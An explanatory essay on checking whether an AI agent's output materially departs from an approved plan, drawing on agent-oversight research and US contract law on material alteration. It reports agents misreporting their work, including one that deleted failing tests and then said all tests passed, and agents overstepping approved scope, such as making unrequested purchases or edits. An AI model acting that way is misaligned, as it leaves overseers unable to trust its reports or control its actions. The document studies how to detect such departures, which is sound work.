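# Deciding when an AI agent's output materially departs from what a person agreed to

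## What it means for an agent's work to depart from an agreement

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a person. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, reasons about it with some independence, and acts toward goals that a user has set. This ability to act separates an agent from a chatbot, which can recommend a hotel but leaves the booking to the user.

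Agents already write a lot of code but do little shopping. More than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) compares that with the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe handled over the same days a year earlier.

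Because an agent's mistakes can cost money or destroy work, many agents can present a plan before they start. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a "plan mode" in which it reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes down the changes it proposes. In most sessions, it cannot edit the program's code until the user responds. The user can approve the plan, rewrite parts of it, or send it back with comments. When approving the plan, the user can also choose to review every edit or to let the agent continue without asking each time.

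A person who approves an agent's plan agrees to a list of commitments, which are items that someone could check one by one, such as a price ceiling or a required feature. The list makes sense only in light of what the person wants to get done. The approved intent therefore consists of the commitments as they stood when the person agreed and the purpose behind them. The artifact is what the agent later delivers, such as a program, a document, a purchase, or a booking. A departure is any difference between the approved intent and the artifact.

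Almost every artifact an agent produces departs in some way from the agreed plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) notes that people delegate through brief, high-level instructions, which leave the agent a good deal of discretion. A plan narrows that discretion but doesn't remove it, because the plan is much shorter than the work it describes. Circumstances also change after approval, as when a price goes up or a product sells out. Some plans contain mistakes that show up only when the agent tries to carry them out. Sometimes the plan is fine and the agent does something else anyway. One complaint the researchers collected from Reddit, in their paraphrase, was "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

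### A constructed example

In this hypothetical case, a clinic wants a website where patients can book appointments. An agent draws up a plan, the clinic approves it, and the agent later delivers a website.

| | Approved plan | Delivered website |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | Five | Four, with all the planned content |
| Calendar | Library X | Library Y, with the same functions |
| Hosting | At most $40 a month | $43 a month |
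| Patient data | Stored in the EU | Stored in the US |
| Visitor tracker | Not mentioned | Present |

A library here is a ready-made package of code, and a visitor tracker is software that records what people do on a site. The agent kept none of the plan's four commitments, if they are read word for word. The tracker, which nobody at the clinic asked for, is a fifth departure. Somebody at the clinic now has to accept the website, refuse it, or ask for changes.

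### Omission, substitution and addition

There are three kinds of departure. An omission leaves out something in the plan, a substitution replaces something in the plan with something else, and an addition brings in something that wasn't in the plan. On the clinic's website, the calendar library, the hosting price and the storage location are substitutions, and the tracker is an addition. The missing page is an omission if the commitment was to five pages, but if it was to the content of five pages, the agent left nothing out and only arranged the content differently. Two careful people may therefore classify the same departure differently because they read the commitment differently.

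It can also be unclear whether an addition departs from the agreement. No plan lists the colour of every button, so an agent that picks one is making a choice that somebody had to make. Adding a tracker is different because the website works without one.

Omissions are hard to see because nothing in the output marks what is missing. *Recommend A, implement A*, a software developer's account of checking an AI assistant's work against its plans, describes a pattern called "feature drop", in which the assistant recommends three related capabilities, builds two, and leaves out the third without saying so. The agent's own report may not reveal the omission. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examines cases where an agent's description of a code change did not match the code. In 45.4% of these mismatches, the description claimed changes the agent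 had not made. In another 22.0%, it left out significant changes the agent had made, so a reader who trusts it will miss additions too.

The same developer encountered a substitution while working on a publishing toolkit. The assistant had argued for a new way of naming files that would prevent clashes. Without anyone's agreement, it then wrote code that instead stopped when it detected a clash, with a switch to override the stop.

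Additions have drawn more study. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 documented incidents involving AI agents and found 261 in which the agent went beyond what the user understood the task to be. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which covers 20,574 real coding sessions, reports that the agent overreached on its own initiative in 10.2% of the episodes where agent and developer were at odds. Typically the agent treated a question about the code as permission to change it, or a narrow task as permission to rebuild the surrounding code.

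Nobody has a good count of which kind of departure is most common. Among the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues extracted from Reddit posts, the agent stopped before finishing the task in 4.5%, departed from an expected or approved course of work in 11.5%, and acted outside the task in 7.5%. These categories correspond only loosely to omission, substitution and addition. People also post about what annoys them, so the percentages may not reflect how often each failure happens. When the researchers gave 73 experienced users descriptions of each failure and asked whether they had encountered it, the answers were unrelated to how often the failure appeared on Reddit.

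### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Does the agent's output differ from the intent the person approved? Does the difference matter? What should happen next? People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

*Wink* (2026), a paper on how coding agents can recover from misbehaviour, counts any deviation from the user's original requirements as "specification drift". This definition answers the first question but not the second, since all five departures on the clinic's website would count as specification drift.

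The file-naming case in *Recommend A, implement A* separates the question of whether code follows the plan from the question of whether it does what the developer needs. The agreed scheme built each filename from an article's date and short title, so two articles that shared both would have had the same filename. Code that follows this plan exactly would still be rejected, since the toolkit has to keep a separate file for every article. Code that names files by a permanent record number departs from the plan but does what the toolkit needs. The developer would not accept that code straight away either, but here the two sides amend the plan and can leave the code as it is. This rule is strict because it requires fresh agreement for every unannounced design change, including improvements. Anyone who extended it to small choices would face constant questions.

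A departure is material when it is serious enough to change the legal or practical consequence, so that the person may refuse the work or the agent must ask again. Whether a departure is material does not determine the remedy. Deleting tests from a program may matter as much as buying a nonrefundable ticket for the wrong date, but the tests may take only a minute to restore from the project's history, while the ticket purchase cannot be undone.

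### Purpose and the amount of change

The amount of change is a poor measure of how much a departure matters because it can either overstate or understate it, although a computer can easily count changed lines or words.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes a sample audit in which a user asked an agent to fix a bug in how a program read dates. The agent fixed the bug, but it also reformatted the whole file, renamed three internal functions, and deleted two tests elsewhere that had been failing before the session began. (A test is a small piece of code that checks whether the rest works.) Its final report mentioned the tidying and said that all tests now passed, but did not mention the deletions. Although reformatting can change every line of a file, the audit treats it as easy to undo and notes that the agent disclosed it. The audit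 bases its score on the two deleted tests. People keep tests to find out when something is broken, so a report that all tests pass is much less useful when the failing ones have been deleted.

A difference of a few lines can also determine whether the work succeeds. *Adversarial Review* (2026) compares two attempts at one small task, adding an option to a function that writes tables in an astronomy library. The first attempt took 24 lines, did what the task required and passed the hidden tests. The second took 32 lines and failed. It added the option, but it also removed an existing setting and added a new method for reading tables, because a second AI model reviewing the plan had raised a hypothetical case that the task did not cover.

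A small departure from an agreement can matter even more when an agent is making purchases. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a traveller who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent stays within the budget, but the hotel it picks is a 40-minute trip from the beach, the fare doesn't include checked bags, and the flights are for the wrong weekend and can't be refunded. The wrong weekend may differ from the right one by only a digit or two in the booking record, yet the family cannot take the trip it wanted. Every payment was authorized, and Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* explains that banks tend to treat such purchases as the customer's responsibility. Wagman argues that a spending limit sets how much an agent may spend but not what the money is for.

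A person's purpose can include more than a working result. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students carry out five everyday tasks with an agent, OpenClaw. The students often regretted that the agent had acted without showing them first, even when they rated the outcome a success. They reacted most strongly when it emailed a professor. Trust fell to 3.10 on a five-point scale, and the wish to be asked first rose to 4.65. They reacted less strongly when it checked which version of an assignment to hand in, although the stakes were higher. Twenty students at one university are limited evidence, but the result fits common sense. Someone who wants a good email may also want to decide what goes out under their name, and writing the email well doesn't satisfy that second wish.

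But plans often leave out the purpose. A ceiling of $40 a month might be a rough guess at a fair price or the exact amount of a grant, and the plan would read the same either way. Similarly, a clinic might insist on library X because its staff know how to maintain it, or it might have approved the name without having heard of it.

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A check, whether done by a person or a program, compares the artifact with the approved intent and flags departures that seem material. It can raise a false alarm by flagging a departure that the person who approved the intent would have accepted, or miss a departure that they would have refused. Because both errors depend on that person's judgment, a check can correctly identify a difference and still raise a false alarm.

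False alarms make people pay less attention to later warnings. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Part of that gap exists because most single requests concern safe, routine commands. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in the same announcement, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one ordinary permission request with a plainly dangerous command. About 17% of testers blocked the command when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did so after fifty or more earlier requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with automatic review, and the testers may have been careless from the start because they were not working on their own projects. Still, one would expect this decline among people who had already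 approved dozens of requests.

When a person misses a departure, the damage comes later, and they may not see it. In Mittal and colleagues' study, 73 users rated how serious each kind of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61 across 23 categories). They rated needless requests for permission among the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5, and taking consequential steps without asking among the severe ones that were hard to notice.

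One missed departure looks worse than one false alarm on these ratings. But false alarms are numerous, and a person who has learned to dismiss them will also dismiss a flag that marks a serious departure. Flagging everything doesn't solve this problem. A check that did so would never miss a departure, but on the clinic's website it would raise five flags and leave the clinic to sort through them alone.

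## Recording what was approved and comparing it exactly

The strictest check requires no judgment when it is run. Someone writes what the person approved as a list of fields and values, and the approval applies only to that version of the list. A program then compares each field with the artifact, and any mismatch fails the check. For the clinic's website, the result might look like this.

| Field | Approved value | Delivered value | Result |
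|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pages | 5 | 4 | Fails |
| Calendar library | X | Y | Fails |
| Monthly hosting price | At most $40 | $43 | Fails |
| Location of patient data | EU | US | Fails |
| Third-party trackers | None | One | Fails |

Whoever wrote these fields has already decided what matters. They recorded the number of pages, so the website fails even though it has all the planned content. They could have listed the functions the calendar needs, in which case library Y would have passed. The clinic's plan didn't mention trackers, so without the last row the program would have nothing to compare the tracker with.

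Some fields hold a condition, which the artifact must meet exactly. Others allow a tolerance, a range within which the person accepts a departure without being asked. The clinic might make EU storage a condition but accept a hosting price of up to $45. A program can apply both, as long as someone has written down the tolerance beforehand.

### How EffectMatch compares changes

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a program that stands between an agent and business software such as a database. It compares the lasting changes that an agent's action makes with the changes that someone approved. In the paper's main example, the approver agrees to change the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid" and nothing else. The agent sends the right command and the database reports success. But a trigger in the database, a rule that runs automatically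 when a record changes, also adds a notification that nobody approved. A check of only the agent's command would miss this extra change.

EffectMatch first puts the approved changes into canonical form, a fixed way of writing them so that two descriptions of the same change are identical. The approved changes form a collection *A*, and the changes the program later observes form a collection *E*. Repeats count in both, so paying an invoice twice differs from paying it once. Here both collections contain the change of status, but only *E* contains the new notification.

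The program also binds the approval to one execution. The approval specifies its source, the current state of the task, the version of the plan and the single attempt it covers. If someone later blocks the vendor, the approval lapses, even though the command to pay the invoice is the same. Starting the action uses up the approval, and a crash does not restore it, so an agent that tries again cannot pay twice on one approval.

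Next, the database carries out the command provisionally. EffectMatch reads every table registered for checking, including tables that the approval doesn't mention, and compares *E* with *A*. There are three possible results:

- **Exact:** *E* equals *A*, and the program has established that it observed every change within its scope. It makes the changes permanent.
- **Diverged:** the observation is complete, but *E* differs from *A*. The program undoes everything, including the change of status that the person did approve.
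- **Indeterminate:** the program cannot establish that it saw every change, so it does not report success.

EffectMatch saves the result so that a later step cannot treat a rejected action as finished. Some outside services don't allow provisional changes. With those, EffectMatch can restrict the request beforehand and read the outcome afterwards, but it cannot reverse a payment that has already gone through.

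Even this comparison depends on a choice about which differences count. One setting records only which tables changed and how many times. It would treat two imports of 200 customers as identical even if a customer's name differed between them, so other settings compare the values too. In some shopping tests, the researchers ignored the order of items in the cart and allowed the system's ID numbers for new items to differ. The people who set up the check chose these tolerances before it ran.

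### What the experiments found

For twelve public tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, the researchers worked out the approved result from the request, the starting data and the business rules before running anything. They then planted faults by leaving out a change, repeating one, altering a value or changing an extra field. EffectMatch rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result and saved all 36 runs without a planted fault. A simpler system, which undid the work only when a tool reported an error, accepted all 117 wrong results.

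One task shows how strict the comparison is. A customer had ordered a phone and a phone case, and after the phone arrived, wanted to cancel whatever could still be cancelled. The approved result cancelled the case and refunded 35 units of currency. When the researchers raised the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected the whole result, although the cancellation was correct. A shop might accept a difference of one unit, but nobody had recorded a tolerance for the refund.

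The check was more lenient about how the work got done. The researchers repeated a change in 36 runs, and in 27 of them the task still ended in the approved state. EffectMatch accepted all 27, while the simpler system blocked 12 of them because a tool had reported an error. EffectMatch also caught additions that a check of the goal alone would miss. In 12 runs of another test, the task succeeded but an extra reminder appeared. The benchmark's own checks passed all 12 runs, but EffectMatch rejected them.

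Another experiment shows why the comparison has to come after the action. The researchers made 38 pairs of cases, each with one clean run and one run with a hidden extra effect. They asked a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approve or withhold each action based on the information available beforehand. That information was the same for both runs in a pair, so no judge could have told them apart. The model approved the action in 8 pairs and withheld it in 30, which would have allowed 8 hidden effects and withheld 30 clean actions. Comparing the results afterward distinguished the two runs in all 38 pairs.

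EffectMatch rejects any difference in the fields it observes, so a perfect score on planted faults means that it collected and compared the changes reliably. The experiments did not test whether any of the rejections were false alarms. People wrote the specifications of the approved results for the twelve tasks by hand. A larger test of 206 tasks used the saved result of an earlier correct run as the reference, which is not available when a person asks an agent to do something for the first time.

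The tasks also suited the method, because when an agent edits an existing database, someone can often calculate the one correct result, and "everything else stays the same" has a clear meaning. The clinic's website didn't exist before the agent built it, so every line is a change, and nobody could have listed the approved lines in advance. The clinic can compare the hosting price and the storage location exactly, but not the website as a whole.

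### Changes after approval

One option is to cancel an approval whenever the plan or the work changes. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach at MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product and uses agents to write its software. Each approval there is a receipt that records the approver, the action, its target and scope, and the exact version of the code. Any new version voids the approval, however small the change.

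In one case, a review led to a new version of the code after the previous version had passed its tests. The system cancelled the approval and discarded the test results, so nobody had to decide whether the new version was close enough to the old one. About an hour later, the reviewing agent stopped because it found that the latest automated checks still referred to an earlier state of the project.

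This approach can delay work. Earlier in the same case, someone answered a plan with the approval phrase and some additional text. The system accepted only the exact phrase, so the work waited about two hours for a second reply. The delay was needless if the extra text was just a thank-you, but justified if it expressed a reservation. The evidence is also weak, because it comes from a single episode of this kind reported by the company's own staff.

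Another answer is to decide in advance which changes the approval covers. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes EBL-Core, a set of rules for actions such as bank transfers. Its record of the approved intent separates the choices an agent may still make, called permitted refinements, from constraints it may not change. For example, a traveller could fix the dates but let the agent pick any of three hotels. The agent must settle every open choice before it asks for permission to act, so it cannot get permission for a booking and select the hotel later. EBL-Core then checks whether each choice falls within the permitted range and whether the fixed constraints still hold. From that point it is as strict as MewDesign's system, because the permission covers one exact action and a different recipient or amount needs a new decision.

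Wu and colleagues tested a small implementation for money transfers. Its decisions matched the expected ones in 34 fixed cases. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use one permission arrived at the same time, and exactly one succeeded. These results are good evidence that a program can follow the rules, but the tests didn't examine whether people can list the right refinements before the work starts.

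*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) calls a change "authorization-relevant" if it could affect what an agent may do, and "authority-material" only if a fresh evaluation actually alters the agent's permissions. Suppose a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41 of its permissions, and the order waits in a queue. An evaluation of new market evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. The old approval no longer works, so the order needs a new one. The version number would have stayed at 41 if the evaluation had left the permissions unchanged.

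As in contract law, this use of "material" depends on a change's effect rather than its size, but it covers much less. For example, replacing the clinic's calendar library might leave the agent's permissions unchanged and still be a reason to refuse the website.

Cancelling the approval after every change makes sense when changes are rare and asking again takes little effort. It also protects against a mistake that sorting can introduce. If the clinic's plan had permitted any calendar library with the same functions, library Y would have passed without a question. That would have been a missed departure if the clinic had wanted library X because its staff knew how to maintain it, and whoever wrote the rule had forgotten this.

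Recording the reasons for changes can help with such cases. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a draft standard in which an approval is a signed decision. When a person edits an agent's draft, the record keeps the exact differences, the person's reason, and a content hash (a short code computed from the content that makes later alterations detectable). In one of their examples, a reviewer changes the credit offered to a customer and notes that it is a goodwill adjustment. Someone who reads only the final amount could mistake the change for the correction of an error.

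### Payment mandates

Payment companies are building similar records for purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the buyer agreed to. In the original version, an intent mandate holds the request and its limits, such as the permitted sellers, an expiry time and whether the items must be refundable. A cart mandate holds the exact items and their price. A payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

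A buyer who is present signs the cart, and a program can then compare the charge with the cart. When the agent shops alone, the buyer signs only the intent mandate beforehand, and the agent later puts together a cart that is supposed to fit the mandate.

American Express introduced its Intent Intelligence Framework in October 2026. According to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026), the framework is meant to verify a customer's intent before an agent completes a purchase, and each transaction must follow the preferences and limits the customer has set. Merchants, card issuers and card networks also need to know what a customer authorized an agent to do, but they don't routinely exchange this information today. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a way for them to look it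 up.

A reliable record of the authorization would settle some disputes, because it could prove that the buyer signed a particular mandate and that nobody altered it afterwards. It would not prove that the purchase matched the mandate. In Wagman's example of a family holiday with a $5,000 budget, a program could catch the flights on the wrong weekend if the mandate had a field for travel dates, and the nonrefundable fare if it had a field for refundability. The hotel 40 minutes from the beach is harder to catch. Google's original intent mandate includes a description of the request in ordinary language, which the agent writes and the buyer confirms. If that description asks for a hotel "near the beach", a valid signature proves that the buyer agreed to those words but doesn't establish how near the hotel had to be.

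A vague mandate could hurt the buyer in a dispute with the bank, because a signed mandate for "a family holiday up to $5,000" is evidence that the buyer authorized the purchase. Whether the agent had legal authority to bind the buyer is a separate question. A cart can also match the mandate in every field while the hotel room is nothing like its listing.

### Errors in turning a request into a record

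So far we have assumed that the record correctly states what the person wanted. But a language model often writes the record, and it can produce a well-formed record of the wrong request.

Ko and Lin (2026), in *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, tested this on four simulated production lines where robots sort surgical instruments. They gave three language models the same request three times each. The request set an output target for line 1 and asked for a simulation of all four lines. All nine answers had the required fields and the right types of value, but only two passed a strict check of their meaning. Of the other seven, four applied the target to all four lines and three asked for clarification that the request didn't call for.

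Nine answers to a single request are too few to give a general error rate. The researchers also used models that a company can run on its own server, and more capable models may do better. But the same gap appeared when they tested their whole system with one of these models. All 12 outputs checked for structure passed, while 13 of the 27 cases checked for meaning failed.

In one of those failures, an operator asked the system to handle instruments other than scissors first, but the model recorded the rule as "first come, first served". The simulation followed the recorded rule and reported no deviation from it, even though the plan departed from the operator's request. The system eventually rejected the plan, but only because its output was too low. A more productive plan with the same mistake could have passed.

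Someone has to compare the record with the original request to find an error in the record, because comparing the artifact with the record more carefully cannot reveal it. EffectMatch makes this possible by showing the approver the same canonical content that it will later compare with the artifact. This protection depends on the approver reading that content carefully, which becomes less likely after dozens of routine approvals.

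### Errors in connecting the record to the artifact

A check can also go wrong when the record is correct, because the program's information about the artifact may be wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, had agents design metal brackets with engineering software. One requirement was at least 4 mm of metal between every mounting hole and the edge of the plate. In one design, the agent moved a hole 15.5 mm to the right, which put its centre 120.5 mm along a plate about 120 mm long. The system accepted the design even though the centre of the hole was beyond the edge of the plate.

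The software that produced the bracket had detected the problem and reported that the design no longer preserved the mounting interface, the arrangement of holes by which the bracket attaches to other parts. But the code that passed this output to the check always reported "MATCH", whatever the output contained, so the check compared the requirement with a constant.

A second safeguard, an audit script that checked the accepted designs afterwards, failed because it misread the distance a hole had moved as the hole's distance from the edge. It passed 17 of the 18 bracket designs, although the software had marked all 18 as failing to preserve the mounting interface. The researchers fixed the error and reran the check on the old records. It rejected all 18 and accepted one normal design. This was only a limited test of the repair, because the researchers calculated the clearances from the software's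 own records and did not measure the finished shapes.

A requirement can also lack a check. If a person approved both the width of a channel and the diameter of a hole, a program that measures only the width may report that everything it checked is correct. Wang and colleagues propose listing each requirement beside its check and treating a missing check as an unknown, which prevents an overall pass. EffectMatch's "indeterminate" result works similarly. Both methods help only with requirements that somebody has listed.

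### Commitments without a field

A clinic might also ask for a website that suits its patients, and a design agency might promise a brochure that suits the client. These are real commitments, and a client could reasonably refuse work that doesn't meet them, but neither gives a value to write in the approved column.

One option is to replace the commitment with things a program can measure, such as the client's brand colours, a maximum sentence length or a minimum text size, but a brochure can satisfy all of these and still embarrass the client. Recording the purpose also helps little if the program cannot apply it. EBL-Core's record has a purpose field, but the rule that decides whether an action fits the record does not test the purpose separately. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an action can pass without achieving its declared purpose.

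The agency could instead add a field called "suits the client" and accept only the value "yes". The comparison would then be exact, but filling in the field would require looking at the brochure. The client could do this, or a language model could read the brochure alongside the original request.

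## The law of material alteration

Courts once compared contract documents about as strictly as EffectMatch compares changes to a database. A contract usually begins with an offer, a proposal that becomes binding when the other side accepts it. Under the mirror-image rule, a reply counted as an acceptance only if it matched the offer exactly. A reply that added or changed anything was a counteroffer, which rejected the offer and replaced it with a new one.

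In 1915, New York's highest court let a buyer back out of a rubber purchase because the buyer's own order had added a term. Poel & Arnold had written to the Brunswick-Balke-Collender Company to confirm a sale of twelve tons at $2.42 a pound. Two days later the company sent a letter that ordered the rubber and required Poel & Arnold to acknowledge the order promptly. The market then changed, the purchase no longer made sense for the company, and it backed out. The court treated the letter as a counteroffer because the demand for an acknowledgment was new, and Poel & Arnold had never accepted it. *The Limits of Limiting Liability in the Battle of the Forms* (Marks, 2006) calls the result absurd. Poel & Arnold had already confirmed the same deal in writing, and the acknowledgment became an issue only after the company wanted a way out.

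The rule also caused trouble when both sides went through with the deal. Businesses often order and confirm on preprinted forms that match on price and quantity but differ in the fine print, which few people read. If the seller's confirmation differed from the buyer's order, it was a counteroffer, and the buyer accepted it by taking the goods. All the fine print in the last form sent, usually the seller's, therefore became part of the contract. Marks notes that some scholars doubt that judges ever applied the rule this mechanically.

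### Section 2-207, step by step

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law for business transactions that American states enact as their own statute. Article 2 covers sales of goods, and its section 2-207 deals with replies that don't match the offer.

A court first decides whether the two sides have a contract. Under New York State Senate's *Additional Terms in Acceptance or Confirmation* (2014), a definite and timely reply is an acceptance even if it contains additional or different terms, unless it expressly makes acceptance conditional on the other side's agreement to those terms. Courts read this exception narrowly, so a party that wants to use it must state plainly that it won't go ahead without that agreement.

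This leniency doesn't extend to the central terms of a bargain. If a seller offers two carloads at $10,000 each and the buyer "accepts" one carload at $5,000, they have no contract. *Dueling, Dickering, and Delivering* (Raphelson and Quasarano, 2014) reports that Michigan's Court of Appeals still applies the mirror-image rule to "dickered terms", the ones the parties negotiated.

Once there is a contract, the court treats each added term as a proposal. If either party is not a merchant, the term remains a proposal until the other side agrees to it. A merchant here is someone who deals in goods of the kind being sold, or whose occupation implies special knowledge of them.

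Between merchants, an added term enters the contract automatically unless one of three things is true:

- the offer expressly limited acceptance to its own terms;
- the added term would materially alter the contract;
- the other side has already objected, or objects within a reasonable time after learning of the term.

When one of these exceptions applies, the added term is excluded but the contract remains in force. Under the mirror-image rule, by contrast, a mismatch either destroyed the deal or replaced all its terms.

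Sometimes the documents don't form a contract, but the seller ships, the buyer pays, and both behave as if they had one. The law still recognizes a contract, which consists of the terms on which the documents agree, and the Code's default rules fill the gaps.

### Surprise or hardship

The statute doesn't define "materially alter". The Code's official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes alongside its version of the section, describe material terms as those that would "result in surprise or hardship" if they became part of the contract without the other party's express awareness. Comment 4 gives examples of clauses that are normally material and comment 5 gives examples that are not, but many of the examples in the two comments concern the same subjects.

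| Subject | Normally material | Normally not material |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complain about goods | Materially shorter than is customary or reasonable | Reasonable and within customary limits |
| Late payment | Seller may cancel if the buyer misses any invoice | Interest on overdue invoices, within the range of trade practice |
| Shortfalls and defects | A guarantee of 90% or 100% delivery where the trade allows more leeway | No right to reject goods for defects within customary trade tolerances |
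| Legal protection | No standard warranties, where they would normally apply | Reasonable limits on remedies |

The subject of a clause therefore rarely decides whether it is material. A deadline for complaints can be material or immaterial, depending on the custom of the trade. The delivery example concerns a cannery, whose suppliers can't know exactly how much a harvest will yield. A 90% delivery guarantee might be unremarkable in a trade with steadier production. Custom sets the tolerance, in the sense used for automated checks, when the parties haven't written one down.

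Two disputes over taxes show how much this matters. In *Bayway Refining Company v. Oxygenated Marketing and Trading*, a refinery sold 60,000 barrels of a gasoline ingredient to a trading firm, OMT. The refinery's confirmation referred to its general terms but did not include them. One of those terms made the buyer pay any taxes on the sale. OMT had not registered for a tax exemption, so the sale produced a federal tax bill of $464,035.12, and the refinery wanted OMT to pay it.

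OMT's executives described the clause as "contract by ambush". Jacobs (2000), who wrote the appeal court's opinion in *Bayway Refining Company v. Oxygenated Marketing and Trading A.G*, accepted that they were surprised but held that OMT also had to show that the clause would have surprised a reasonable petroleum merchant. OMT offered no evidence of that, while two industry experts testified that buyers customarily pay such taxes, and one of them could not recall a buyer ever refusing. The court therefore held that the clause was not material, and OMT had to pay the tax.

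In the other dispute, Union Carbide sold plastic sausage casings to Oscar Mayer. A clause on the back of its invoices required the buyer to pay all taxes that the seller "may be required to pay" on the sale. For years Union Carbide left two sales taxes off its invoices because it believed it did not owe them. Illinois disagreed and charged it $88,000 in back taxes on the Oscar Mayer sales, plus $55,000 in interest. Union Carbide then tried to recover the money from Oscar Mayer.

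Judge Posner (1991), in *Union Carbide Corporation v. Oscar Mayer Foods Corporation*, doubted that the clause covered back taxes, but held that if it did, it was a material alteration. A customer that sees a higher tax on an invoice can pay it and then switch suppliers. Switching would not have spared Oscar Mayer a bill for sales made years before, and it had no way to estimate how large that bill might be.

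Whether the clauses were material depended on whether the buyer could foresee the obligation and limit it. The clause that cost more than $460,000 was immaterial because OMT could have avoided the tax by registering. Union Carbide's clause would have cost the buyer $143,000, but it was material because Union Carbide was best placed to prevent its own mistake.

Posner also restated the test in a form that is easier to use, under which an alteration is material if "consent to it cannot be presumed". On this reading, only surprise matters. Hardship is a consequence of an unexpected term taking effect, and a party can't escape a term it should have expected just because it turned out to be expensive. Other courts treat hardship as a separate ground. Jacobs left the question open, since OMT's loss was "limited, routine and self-inflicted" and would not have qualified as hardship anyway. According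 to Raphelson and Quasarano, Michigan courts still consider both surprise and hardship, and treat hardship mainly as an economic question.

Posner's position is more persuasive. By the time a case reaches court, the clause at issue almost always imposes a hardship on someone, so a separate hardship test would make nearly every disputed clause material.

### When silence counts as consent

Section 2-207 can bind a merchant to a term the merchant never responded to. The official comments justify this on the ground that it is fair and commercially sound to assume agreement if no answer comes within a reasonable time. Jacobs strengthened this default by requiring the party that wants to keep a term out to show that it is material. If neither side produces any evidence, the term goes in. Nearly every court that has considered the point agrees.

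Silence has less effect when the term is material. The party that added it needs some other reason to believe that the other side consented, usually from their earlier dealings. In one case that Marks describes, a buyer knew that the seller had disclaimed certain warranties, asked about the disclaimer, and then used the warranty that remained. The court treated this conduct as assent. Oscar Mayer had also received a series of invoices with the tax clause on the back, but Posner would not infer consent from its silence because the clause was at best ambiguous about back taxes.

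General contract law, which governs most agreements for services, is more cautious. Davis (2017), in *Contracts in United States Common Law*, reproduces the relevant rule from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American judge-made law. Silence accepts an offer of services in only three situations:

- the person takes the benefit of the services, having had a reasonable chance to reject them and reason to know that the provider expected payment;
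- the person had reason to understand that silence could signal agreement, and does intend to agree;
- earlier dealings, or something similar, make it reasonable to expect a refusal from anyone who doesn't agree.

A long run of unchallenged forms in earlier dealings makes it reasonable for the sender to assume consent, but it doesn't show that anyone read them. Repetition can strengthen the legal case for consent while people pay less attention to what they're accepting, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment with permission requests.

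### Three approaches to clauses that limit liability

Sellers often add a clause that excludes consequential damages, which are losses that follow from a breach, such as profits a buyer loses because goods arrive late. Neither comment settles whether such a clause is a material alteration. The clause can leave the buyer with a refund and a large uncompensated loss, which sounds like hardship. But comment 5 allows reasonable limits on remedies and refers to section 2-719 of the Code, which lets businesses exclude consequential damages unless the exclusion is unconscionable (roughly, grossly unfair). Section 2-719 also sets aside a limited remedy that "fails of its essential purpose". Marks found that courts had taken three different approaches to these clauses.

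Some courts hold that these clauses are always material. In *Winter Panel*, a manufacturer bought chemicals to make foam-insulated building panels, and the panels warped. The supplier's invoices excluded consequential damages. The court held that a term shifting this much commercial risk is significant in any contract and could not become part of the agreement without the buyer's express awareness.

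Other courts hold that the clauses are not material as long as they satisfy section 2-719. In *Kathenes*, a cap flew off a soda bottle and struck a woman in the eye, and the bottler tried to recover its losses from the company that made the bottle. The bottle maker's form limited its liability to the contract price, and the court enforced the limit. Buyers can still win under this approach. In *Hydraform*, a steel supplier delivered late, some of the steel was defective, and the replacements were late too. The clause limiting the buyer's remedies was part of the contract, but the court refused to apply it because a promise of replacement steel is little use to a stove maker who can't get the steel in time.

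The remaining courts examine each case for surprise or hardship. In *Horning*, a company ordered glass by telephone, and the supplier sent a form the next day with sixteen terms on the back. The glass was defective, the replacement took five months, and the buyer lost $19,000. The court found that the buyer had not shown surprise, but it still excluded the clause that shifted such losses to the buyer. It found hardship because the supplier had reason to know about the potential loss and had tried to shift it through boilerplate. Under Posner's reading of the test, the clause would have stayed in the contract.

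*Chateaugay*, a later case about bearing pads for a bridge, narrowed the inquiry. The clause stays in the contract unless the buyer proves that it was an unreasonable surprise or unconscionable, or that the limited remedy failed of its essential purpose. Some of the pads came a year late, but the buyer proved none of these, so the clause stayed in.

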